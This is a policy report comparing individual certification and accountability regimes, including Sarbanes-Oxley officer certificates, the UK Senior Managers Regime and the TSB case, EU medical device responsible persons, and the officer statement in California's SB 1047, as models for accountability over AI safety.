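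The case for the change is strongest for small firms, which have to pay for a specialist's availability even when their product is simple and rarely changes. Formal qualifications are also only a rough guide to competence. Under the present rules, a law graduate with one year's experience of wheelchairs could become the PRRC for a heart implant. But a PRRC who cannot block a release has to persuade people, which requires being knowledgeable and being present when the decision is made, and the proposal relaxes the rules on both. *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the PRRC should be permanently available whatever the company's size.

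The reform is not yet law. In mid-2026, the Council of the EU noted that the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament's public health committee has backed revisions that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final version, and until it applies, companies must follow the 2017 rules on who can be a PRRC.

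## CEO and CFO certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's CEO and CFO must certify every annual and quarterly report it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Unlike a PRRC, they can stop the report from going out. But they usually know less about the details than a Qualified Person does, because a large company records millions of transactions a year and neither officer will have seen more than a handful.

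### Enron, WorldCom and the sworn statements of 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after several large accounting frauds. Enron, an energy trader, had moved debts into partnerships that did not appear in its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars in running costs as investments, which made its losses look like profits. Congress said it aimed to protect investors by making corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable, according to the law journal comment *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*. President George W. Bush called the Act the "most far-reaching reforms of American business practices" since Franklin Roosevelt's time (quoted in Romano 2005, an article critical of the Act).

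Officers who signed false reports were already liable for them, as the SEC acknowledged in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies’ Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put the new certificate into effect. The certificate added a list of specific steps that the CEO and CFO had to say they had taken. This made it harder to sign a report unread and plead ignorance later.

Before Congress acted, the SEC proposed a certificate on June 14 and issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* on June 27, two days after WorldCom's admission. The order applied to companies with more than $1.2 billion in annual revenue. Their chief executives and finance chiefs had to swear that the latest reports were accurate, or swear to the facts that would make that statement incorrect. They also had to declare whether they had reviewed the statement with the audit committee, the group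 of directors that oversees the company's auditors.

The order covered 947 companies, and 704 of them faced a deadline of August 14. A week before, officers at only 87 had filed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. Most of the others filed in time. In its final count, the SEC (2002) found that 691 companies were due that day and that officers at 16 had filed an explanation or other wording instead of the standard certificate. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, said the exercise "had the desired effect".

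The SEC's order showed that nearly all executives will sign if the alternative is to explain in public why they can't, but it is poor evidence that they checked anything. The SEC estimated that each statement would take about 25 hours on average, which is enough time to question the finance staff but not to redo a large company's accounts. Still, letting officers explain instead of certify was good design, because an officer with doubts could obey the order without lying.

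### The section 302 certificate

Section 302 of the Act lists six things that the officers must certify. The SEC turned the list into a fixed text, which signers may not change, even if the change looks trivial. They also may not have anyone sign for them under a power of attorney.

The officer first states that he or she has reviewed the report. The Act does not specify how closely the officer must read it, but an officer who signs without reading it makes a false statement.

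The officer then states that, based on his or her knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. If a company reports record sales but leaves out that its largest customer has just cancelled, the report is probably misleading even if every number in it is right.

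In the third paragraph, which has the same knowledge qualifier, the executive certifies that the figures "fairly present in all material respects" the company's financial condition and results. The SEC chose not to tie this to generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules. In its view, fair presentation also requires suitable accounting policies and any further information investors need for a materially complete picture. An executive therefore can't defend misleading accounts just by showing that each entry followed the rules. Under a similar clause for AI, a certification would be false if the signer knew of a danger that the safety framework's tests did not cover, even if the model had passed them all.

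The fourth paragraph is the most demanding. The officers state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. They also state that they designed these controls so that material information reaches them, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and included their conclusions in it. These statements are not limited to what the officers know. A chief executive who claims not to have been told about a fraud must therefore explain why controls that he or she claimed to have designed and evaluated did not reveal it.

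The SEC widened this part of the certificate to cover "disclosure controls and procedures", which must also bring non-financial information, such as a serious regulatory problem, to the officers in time. The SEC did not prescribe a method, but it recommended that a committee decide what the company must disclose. Its members might include the general counsel, the chief accountant and the head of risk. A company that neglects these procedures can face SEC action even if its report is accurate.

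Under the fifth paragraph, the officers certify that they have told the outside auditors and the audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls and any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. A finance manager who pads expense claims by $2,000 makes no difference to the accounts of a large company, but may also be responsible for much larger sums. The disclosures also create witnesses, because if the officers later deny that they knew about a weakness, the auditors can say whether they were told about it. The sixth paragraph covers significant changes to the controls since the evaluation, including any repairs.

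The certificate thus combines a qualified statement about the accounts with firmer statements about the officers' own work.

### Section 906 and its criminal penalties

Section 906 requires a second, much shorter certificate from the same two officers. Under the U.S. Code, they must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. They do not have to state how they know this or certify anything about controls.

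The statement has no knowledge qualifier, but the offence does require knowledge. An officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer "willfully certifies" the report while knowing this, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. American courts usually take "willfully" to mean that the person knew the facts and also knew they were acting unlawfully. A chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts will probably realise that this is illegal, so the two tiers overlap heavily.

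The text of section 906 sets no penalty for an officer who refuses to certify at all, as the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) reported within months. The Justice Department replied in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2003) that it could prosecute a willful failure to file under the general criminal provision of securities law.

A bigger gap is that the criminal penalties don't cover carelessness. A finance chief who suspects something is wrong and avoids asking may be reckless, but prosecutors still have to prove knowledge. The law journal comment on certification argued for making recklessness a crime as well.

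Civil liability is broader than criminal liability. The SEC can bring a case over a false section 302 certificate, and investors can sue if the certificate was part of a fraud. Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) notes that a false certificate can also help show that an officer is unfit, which can lead to a ban from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Under section 304, the CEO and CFO can both lose a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts.

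### The machinery behind the signature

A chief executive can sign for accounts prepared by others because most of their contents have already been defined, recorded and checked. Suppose a company ships machines on January 3 but counts the sale in December to meet its annual target. Accounting standards determine when the company may count the sale, and the delivery note shows when the machines left. The company's controls should catch the mismatch. If they don't, the outside auditor may find it by checking a sample of sales around the year-end. If everyone misses it, the SEC can demand the documents years later and prove that the December figure was wrong, whether or not any investor lost money.

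The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. In October 2026, its staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Inspectors still find deficient audits, so a clean audit gives a signer good evidence but not proof.

The SEC now wants to remove one of these checks for many companies. Section 404(b) of the Act requires an outside auditor to attest to management's assessment of its financial controls. In May 2026, the SEC proposed keeping this requirement only for the largest companies and raising the threshold for that group from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly traded shares (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). About 1,700 more companies would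 be exempt, according to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. Newly listed companies would also be exempt for their first five years, even technology companies worth more than $1 trillion.

The SEC estimates that the companies affected by its wider package account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly traded shares, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). Audit firms oppose the change, but they also stand to lose more than $400 million in fees. Management would still have to assess its own controls, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. The officers of an exempt company would therefore still certify the controls, but without an independent opinion on whether those controls work.

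A separate SEC proposal would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Proposes To Ease Reporting Burden for Public Companies With Semiannual Reporting*, officers would still certify each report, but only twice a year. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits.

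### The HealthSouth cases

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face a criminal charge under Sarbanes-Oxley. Prosecutors accused him of directing a $2.7 billion fraud that inflated the company's profits from 1996 to 2002. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, charged him with false certification, conspiracy, securities fraud, money laundering and other offenses. Three of the charges were under the tougher, willful tier of section 906.

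In June 2005, a jury acquitted former HealthSouth chief executive Richard Scrushy on all 36 counts then before it, although the government's case had looked strong. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, and five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy. He did not testify. The defence blamed subordinates, including all five finance chiefs, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case* reported. The lead prosecutor acknowledged that the government had failed to prove that Scrushy willfully took part in the crimes, CNN/Money (2005) reported.

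The acquittal is weaker evidence about section 906 than it might seem. Only one of the 36 counts concerned the certificate, as the law professor John Coffee told the Los Angeles Times (2005). Jurors who did not believe that Scrushy had joined the fraud could hardly find that he knew the reports were false. A few months earlier, another jury had convicted WorldCom's former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who also claimed not to have known about the fraud at his company. Ebbers did not face a certification charge, which would probably have added just one more guilty count, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Both results depended on whether the jury believed that the chief executive knew about the fraud, and the certificate did not help to prove that he knew.

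Two of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty in March 2003 to crimes that included false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Both had been close to the accounts and would have struggled to claim ignorance. Prosecutors therefore won certification convictions against people they could probably have convicted of fraud anyway, but not against the chief executive, who was further from the books.

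In civil cases, the SEC has been less willing to excuse executives because they were not closely involved. By April 2004, securities lawyers were interpreting one of its early actions as a sign that a chief executive must do more than get bare assurances from a senior colleague.

### How often certification charges stand alone

The SEC almost never brings a case based on the certification alone. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) examined more than two decades of enforcement and found that certification had become an "add-on claim" and that cases against the CEOs or CFOs of S&P 500 companies were "nearly nonexistent".

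*Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a summary of the article by its authors, reports that from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing a chief executive or finance chief of breaking the certification rule. It brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. It has never brought a standalone case over a negligent certification, and apparently has brought only one over a knowingly false certification. The executives accused have mostly worked at small companies.

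If an officer knew that the accounts were false, the SEC can usually charge fraud, and the certificate adds little. The certificate would matter most against an officer who was merely careless, because fraud is then hard to prove. Steinberg and Steinberg argue that section 302 covers negligence and that the SEC has chosen not to use it. The SEC has settled many certification claims based on negligence, but Steinberg and Steinberg say it adds a fraud claim if the officer fights the case in court.

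The small number of cases could also mean that most officers now check their reports properly. Enforcement counts can't show whether this is true, and studies of company accounts would be better evidence. But the counts do show that a careless officer at a large company has had little reason to fear a case based on the certificate alone.

This may change, because in August 2026 the SEC was assembling a team of lawyers and accountants to spot misleading financial reports (Chambers, 2026, *SEC has a new accounting enforcement unit. What should you do?*). But overall enforcement has fallen to 348 actions in fiscal year 2026, less than half the 2023 total (SEC, 2026). Of the 2026 actions, 113 followed from earlier convictions or court orders. Two-thirds of the other 235 included charges against at least one individual, so the SEC is willing to pursue people, though not necessarily over their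 certifications.

### The proposal to certify aircraft safety

In May 2019, two months after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, The Regulatory Review published *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Sierra Blazer, a law student there. They urged Congress to consider requiring the chief executives of aircraft manufacturers to personally certify safety, as they already certified their companies' accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley.

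The two crashes had killed 346 people. Only lower-level engineers and managers at Boeing had taken part in certifying the aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Prosecutors could charge those employees if they had made false reports, but Coglianese and Blazer argued that this would not change the incentives of top executives, who were under pressure to cut costs and compete with Airbus. Victims' families could sue, but only after a crash, and the chief executive would not personally pay the damages.

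In a 2006 survey, 68% of auditors said the Sarbanes-Oxley certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reports. Directors in a similar survey said it had made chief executives more diligent. These are opinions, and the auditors' firms had gained a major source of fees from the same Act.

Coglianese and Blazer expected critics to object that a chief executive has neither the time nor the expertise to review hundreds of technical tests. They replied that no chief executive checks every bookkeeping entry either, and that Boeing's chief executive, who had two degrees in aerospace subjects, presumably knew more about aircraft than accounting. Even a chief executive without technical training chooses the people who do the safety work, oversees the controls and sets the company's values.

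That answers the point about expertise, but a stronger objection is that accounts mostly describe what has already happened, so an investigator can check them against the records. A certificate that an aircraft is safe predicts how it will behave in conditions that nobody may have tested. A crash would show that the aircraft was dangerous, but it would not prove that the chief executive knew this when signing. If the company's engineers had missed a flaw, the chief executive could have certified the aircraft honestly, and a penalty for knowingly false statements would not apply.

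The objection is much weaker against a certificate about the company's safety controls, which the authors also had in mind. Aviation has written standards, test records and a regulator with access to both. A chief executive could certify, for example, that the company had told the FAA about every significant problem its engineers had found. This claim, like the statements about controls and auditors in section 302, concerns work already done, so the chief executive could check it before the first aircraft carried passengers.

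## The UK Senior Managers Regime for financial firms

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives at banks, insurers and other financial firms responsible for particular parts of the business. If a firm breaks the rules in an executive's area, a regulator can fine the executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator does not have to prove that the executive signed a false statement or knew about the breach, whereas the case against HealthSouth's chief executive failed because prosecutors did not prove that he knew about the fraud.

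Two regulators enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

### Origin in the banking inquiry of 2013

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after traders at several banks had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Four years after the financial crisis, regulators had penalised hardly any senior bankers for their part in it. The Commission published its final report, *Changing banking for good*, in June 2013. In its response, the FCA (2013) summarised the Commission's finding that many senior bankers had worked with very little personal accountability, and had claimed ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions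 when things went wrong. The Commission called this an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" (quoted by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer). For example, if a committee of ten approves a bad product, each member can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs alone.

Regulators already vetted people for important jobs under the Approved Persons Regime. The Commission thought that regime "a complex and confused mess", according to CMS's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015), a law firm's bulletin. Vetting could establish that someone was suitable for a job without specifying what they would be accountable for. The Commission therefore wanted banks to assign their most important responsibilities to specific people, as UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* explained. The Bank of England noted in its response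 that some decisions would still belong to the whole board.

The new regime began on 7 March 2016 with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions. It expanded to 546 insurers in December 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms a year later, according to the FCA.

### How firms allocate responsibility

A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. The regulator assesses whether the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty and competence. It has three months to decide, though the FCA (2026) reported that it settled 94.7% of recent applications within two months. A catch-all function called "other overall responsibility" covers the most senior person in charge of an area who holds no other approved function. Without it, a bank could leave its head of technology outside the regime.

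The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as compliance with the PRA's rules on outsourcing, which a firm must divide among its senior managers. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, filed with the regulator, that lists what he or she answers for. The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how these duties are divided and who reports to whom. The retail bank TSB stated in its map that executives remained "ultimately accountable" for their part of a large IT project even if they had delegated the work.

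These documents give the regulator, in advance, the name of the person who answers for a bank's work, however much of it the bank delegates. AI developers' safety frameworks leave open who is accountable when they give a decision to the chief executive "or a person designated by them".

Firms must check every year that their senior managers are still fit and proper. They must do the same for less senior staff whose jobs could seriously harm the firm or its customers, and give each of them a certificate. This differs from a personal certificate because the firm is vouching for the employee, who does not certify anything.

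### The duty of responsibility

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended, places a "duty of responsibility" on senior managers. To penalise a manager under it, a regulator must prove three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible, at the time, for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

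A large loss or a failed computer system does not satisfy the first element unless the firm also broke a rule. The statement of responsibilities and the map are the obvious evidence for the second element, although a regulator can also look at what the manager did in practice. Most of the argument is likely to be about the third element.

The standard of reasonable steps is objective, so a manager's sincere belief that everything was fine is not enough. It also depends on the job and the circumstances. A chief information officer running a risky, irreversible project has to do more than one replacing laptops, and a manager who took over last week has had less time to find problems. The regulator should judge the manager on what was known at the time, and more than one course of action may have been reasonable.

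A senior manager who took reasonable steps has met the duty even if the firm broke the rules, whereas a Qualified Person certifies full compliance. But the manager's duty applies every day, not just when there is something to sign. A similar duty at an AI company could cover a failure to monitor a model during testing, as in the Hugging Face incident.

This breadth leaves senior managers uncertain about what the duty requires. Officers who sign a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate can read a list of what they are claiming to have done, but senior managers have no such list and may learn only after a failure that a regulator expected one more check. The duty also works only where the firm has rules to break. Banks have very detailed rules, but if an AI developer wrote a vague safety framework, a regulator could prove little under the first element.

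### Why the reversed burden of proof was dropped

The law that Parliament first passed in 2013 would have required the regulator to prove only the first two elements. Managers would then have been liable unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. The Commission had recommended this reversal of the burden of proof to get past the firewall. There was also a practical case for it, since managers know best what they asked and whom they told. The Bank of England noted that the Commission was not recommending strict liability, under which even a careful manager would have been liable.

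Lawyers objected that people should not have to prove their own innocence. CMS's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether reversing the burden of proof was compatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights if criminal proceedings ran alongside the regulator's case or followed it. By 2015, according to CMS, the reversal was the most controversial part of the regime, and many people found it hard to reconcile with established principles of English law. The Treasury was also preparing to extend the regime to almost all financial firms, and such a severe rule would have been harder to justify for a small mortgage broker than for a global bank.

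On 15 October 2015, less than five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it was removing the reversal of the burden of proof. *A change of heart* (Venkata, 2016) points out that both regulators had supported it.

The change probably matters less than the controversy suggests. Regulators can demand documents and interview staff, and a manager with no record of asking questions will look careless regardless of who bears the burden of proof. The burden matters most when the records are thin or ambiguous, because the regulator now loses those cases.

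### The TSB migration

Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, was the first person fined under the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to the law firm Linklaters. The PRA used Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The rule sets the same standard of conduct as the duty of responsibility, but it does not require the regulator to prove separately that the firm committed a breach. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes in unusual detail what the regulator considered inadequate.

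TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to use Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, expecting to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would build, test and run the new system for TSB's 5.2 million customers. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in October 2015, where his job included supervising his former employer.

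SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no contracts for this work. In October 2017, TSB's board heard that the bank still could not understand the full risk from SABIS and its suppliers. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see enough. By February 2018, SABIS had still not finished its system for managing these suppliers.

TSB also had warnings from services it had moved early, including its mobile app, cash machines and fast payments. All the early moves had problems. An October 2017 report by Abarca and other executives found that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from failures was too slow. Even so, TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the main migration.

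Abarca was instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB always intended to migrate only when the bank was ready. But the revised plan soon fell behind schedule too. In January 2018, TSB's risk team warned that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the 15 principles the bank had adopted to keep the migration safe.

### What Abarca accepted from the supplier

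On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm they were ready. The next day it wrote to Abarca, in reply to a request for "comfort" about the platform's performance. SABIS reported some test results and said a few tests remained, but added, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". Three of the four subcontractors had told SABIS they were confident in their infrastructure, and SABIS expected the fourth to agree.

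The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to commit to the migration and give up its fallback option, a separate copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

TSB's approval process was thorough on paper. Executives had to answer a grid of questions about their departments' readiness, store the evidence in a virtual data room and provide a written attestation. External consultants produced more than 40 reports on the programme. But the executives' attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had one extra paragraph about SABIS. He wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

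The board considered the migration on 18 April, with a 972-page memo that included the attestations. The SABIS letter was in the data room but not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on Abarca's paragraph and could not see how tentative the letter was.

TSB moved to the new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve fully. After the move, returning to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible.

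### What further inquiry the PRA expected

The PRA described the confirmations as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". It wanted Abarca to find out which work SABIS and its subcontractors had completed. SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April, the day before the board's decision, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. He also did not ask SABIS to go back to the subcontractors about their unfinished tasks, or check whether SABIS had critically assessed their answers before passing them on.

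The PRA also expected Abarca, months earlier, to have had TSB reassess SABIS after the early services failed, and to have found out whether SABIS was properly testing and monitoring its subcontractors. Having contracts that met the PRA's outsourcing rules was not enough. The rules also apply equally to suppliers in the same group, as SABIS was.

The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or that he had broken the rules deliberately, and it did not accuse him of making a false attestation. He may well have been satisfied with the letter, in which case a law that punished only knowingly false statements would not have applied to him. The PRA penalised him because he had too little reason to be satisfied. An AI executive who approved a release based on an outside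 tester's interim letter could face the same criticism.

The case does not fully settle how much checking is enough. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The technical failures came mainly from faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and SABIS might have answered a second request with another letter expressing confidence. A fresh technical assessment would have been more likely to find the faults. But the PRA faulted Abarca for supervising a supplier poorly, and did not try to show that any particular question would have prevented the failure.

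The PRA based the fine on 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. A 30% discount for settling reduced it to £81,620, roughly a tenth of a year's pay. UK rules forbid insuring against such fines. TSB paid the two regulators a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

### Actions against senior managers

Cases like Abarca's are rare. According to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, which used figures from 2024, the FCA had opened 68 investigations under the regime since 2017 and closed 35, but had issued only two final notices. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) found that since 2022 the FCA had taken action in two senior manager cases and closed 28 without action. The FCA opened 12 new investigations into senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the part of 2024 that its figures covered.

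The PRA later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the business was under effective control. JD Supra reported that this was only the third successful action by either regulator against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps. With so few decisions, managers have little to guide them on what counts as reasonable.

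More recent cases have been about candour. In 2025, the Upper Tribunal upheld a substantial fine on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, in a case about recklessness and openness with the regulator. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* treats it as part of a trend of action against managers who fail to disclose important information. These cases add little to what is known about reasonable steps, but they show that the regulators will pursue an individual over a misleading statement.

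More cases may follow, since six of the FCA's 23 most recently opened investigations concern only individuals, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm adds that regulators think the regime has so far succeeded more through deterrence than enforcement, a claim that cannot be tested by counting cases.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the Treasury and both regulators began consulting on a simpler regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms. A first set of rule changes followed in April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists adjustments, including to criminal record checks, regulatory references and responsibilities maps.

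The larger changes need legislation. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government said it would remove the certification requirement for less senior staff from statute and let the regulators decide what should replace it. Firms had complained that yearly renewal meant thousands of individual assessments, and several said the certificate had become a formality. Firms pay for these assessments, so they had an interest in saying this. A small minority of respondents thought certification reinforced accountability below the top level.

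The government also wants to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute, because firms now have to update the statements even for temporary changes. For some senior posts, a firm could vet the candidate itself and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in May 2026, contains these changes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). By late November the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Commons, as UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows.

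On 22 October, the regulators proposed rules to accompany the bill. The rules would end formal certification for about 139,000 people and save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that these employees were competent and suitable. The FCA acknowledged that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worried about letting firms vet their own senior managers. Those managers would still be bound by the conduct rules and the duty of responsibility, but the regulator might not examine some of them closely until something had gone wrong. The FCA expects to finalise the rules in the first half of 2027 and apply them in the second half, if Parliament passes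 the bill in time.

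## The officer's statement of compliance in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required a senior officer of each large AI developer to sign a yearly statement that the company had complied with the bill's safety rules. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The officer would have had a specific document to prepare and sign, unlike Britain's senior managers, who have no list of the steps they must take. The final bill set no penalty for an officer who signed a false statement. Earlier drafts had put the officer at risk of a perjury charge, but legislators dropped that clause after a fierce dispute.

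The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a poorly supervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

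### How the certificate changed during 2024

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the version history in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The early drafts contained two kinds of certificate, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If it could, it had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to follow the bill's safety rules and certify its compliance each year, with the certificate signed by its chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer.

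The certificate before training was the closest SB 1047 came to making anyone vouch that a model was safe. It was a prediction, because the model did not exist yet. The March version made some allowance for this by treating a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other rules. The text did not specify who at the company had to sign.

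The California Legislature's April 8 draft applied the perjury wording only to the certificate before training. By the end of the month, the wording also covered the officer's annual certificate (*SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, a copy of the later draft). The June 5 draft exempted developers from the safety rules if they had "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and explained that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this exemption (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). Every developer of a covered model would now have to follow the safety rules, and the only remaining certificates were about compliance.

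Under the California Legislature's July 3 draft, a developer had to submit a certificate each year and another within 30 days of first releasing a model, both under penalty of perjury. The Frontier Model Division could prescribe the format of the annual certificate. It also had to review the certificates every year and publish a summary of its findings.

The last big changes came after a committee vote on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the perjury penalty was gone and that certifications had become "statements of compliance". The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, so developers would send their statements to California's Attorney General. Calvin listed three of the division's tasks that had moved to another agency, and reviewing the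 certificates was not one of them. The Attorney General could have read the statements but apparently had no duty to.

In July, the bill did not specify who had to sign the certificate due after a model's release or what it had to contain. The final bill was stricter on this point, requiring the same detailed, officer-signed statement after release as it did each year.

### What the officer would have signed

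Section 22603(f) of the final bill, which the California Legislature sent to the governor in September, required three things in the statement.

The first item required in the statement was an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or "materially enable", and the result of the developer's pre-release assessment. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would presumably have had to discuss attacks on power grids and hospitals.

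The statement also had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework, would not prevent those harms even if everyone followed it. Few companies would volunteer this to a law enforcement official. However, the bill set no scale for the risk, so a developer could have called it "low" without giving a number.

Third, the statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including which materials the officer had reviewed and what testing supported the statement, and give contact details for any third parties the company had relied on to validate compliance. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so or lie. In the TSB case, the British regulator had to reconstruct what the bank's technology chief had asked his supplier. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had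 the officer's account from the start and could have checked it with the third parties.

The officer's statement covered compliance with all of section 22603, which required cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, an annual outside audit, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The section also forbade release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, so an officer who signed would have indirectly claimed that the risk was not unreasonable. The officer did not have to declare the model safe, and could have truthfully signed while describing grave dangers and acknowledging that the safeguards might fail.

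That claim is much harder to check than whether the audit took place. Several of the other duties required "reasonable care", and the bill listed factors for judging it, such as how the developer's protocol compared with those of its rivals, but none was conclusive. The statement therefore combined records that an investigator could check with a judgement on which honest experts might disagree.

The final bill also prescribed no standard wording, whereas the SEC does not let executives change a word of its certificate. Each company's lawyers could have drafted their own text and tried adding a phrase such as "to the best of my knowledge", which can greatly weaken the signer's claim.

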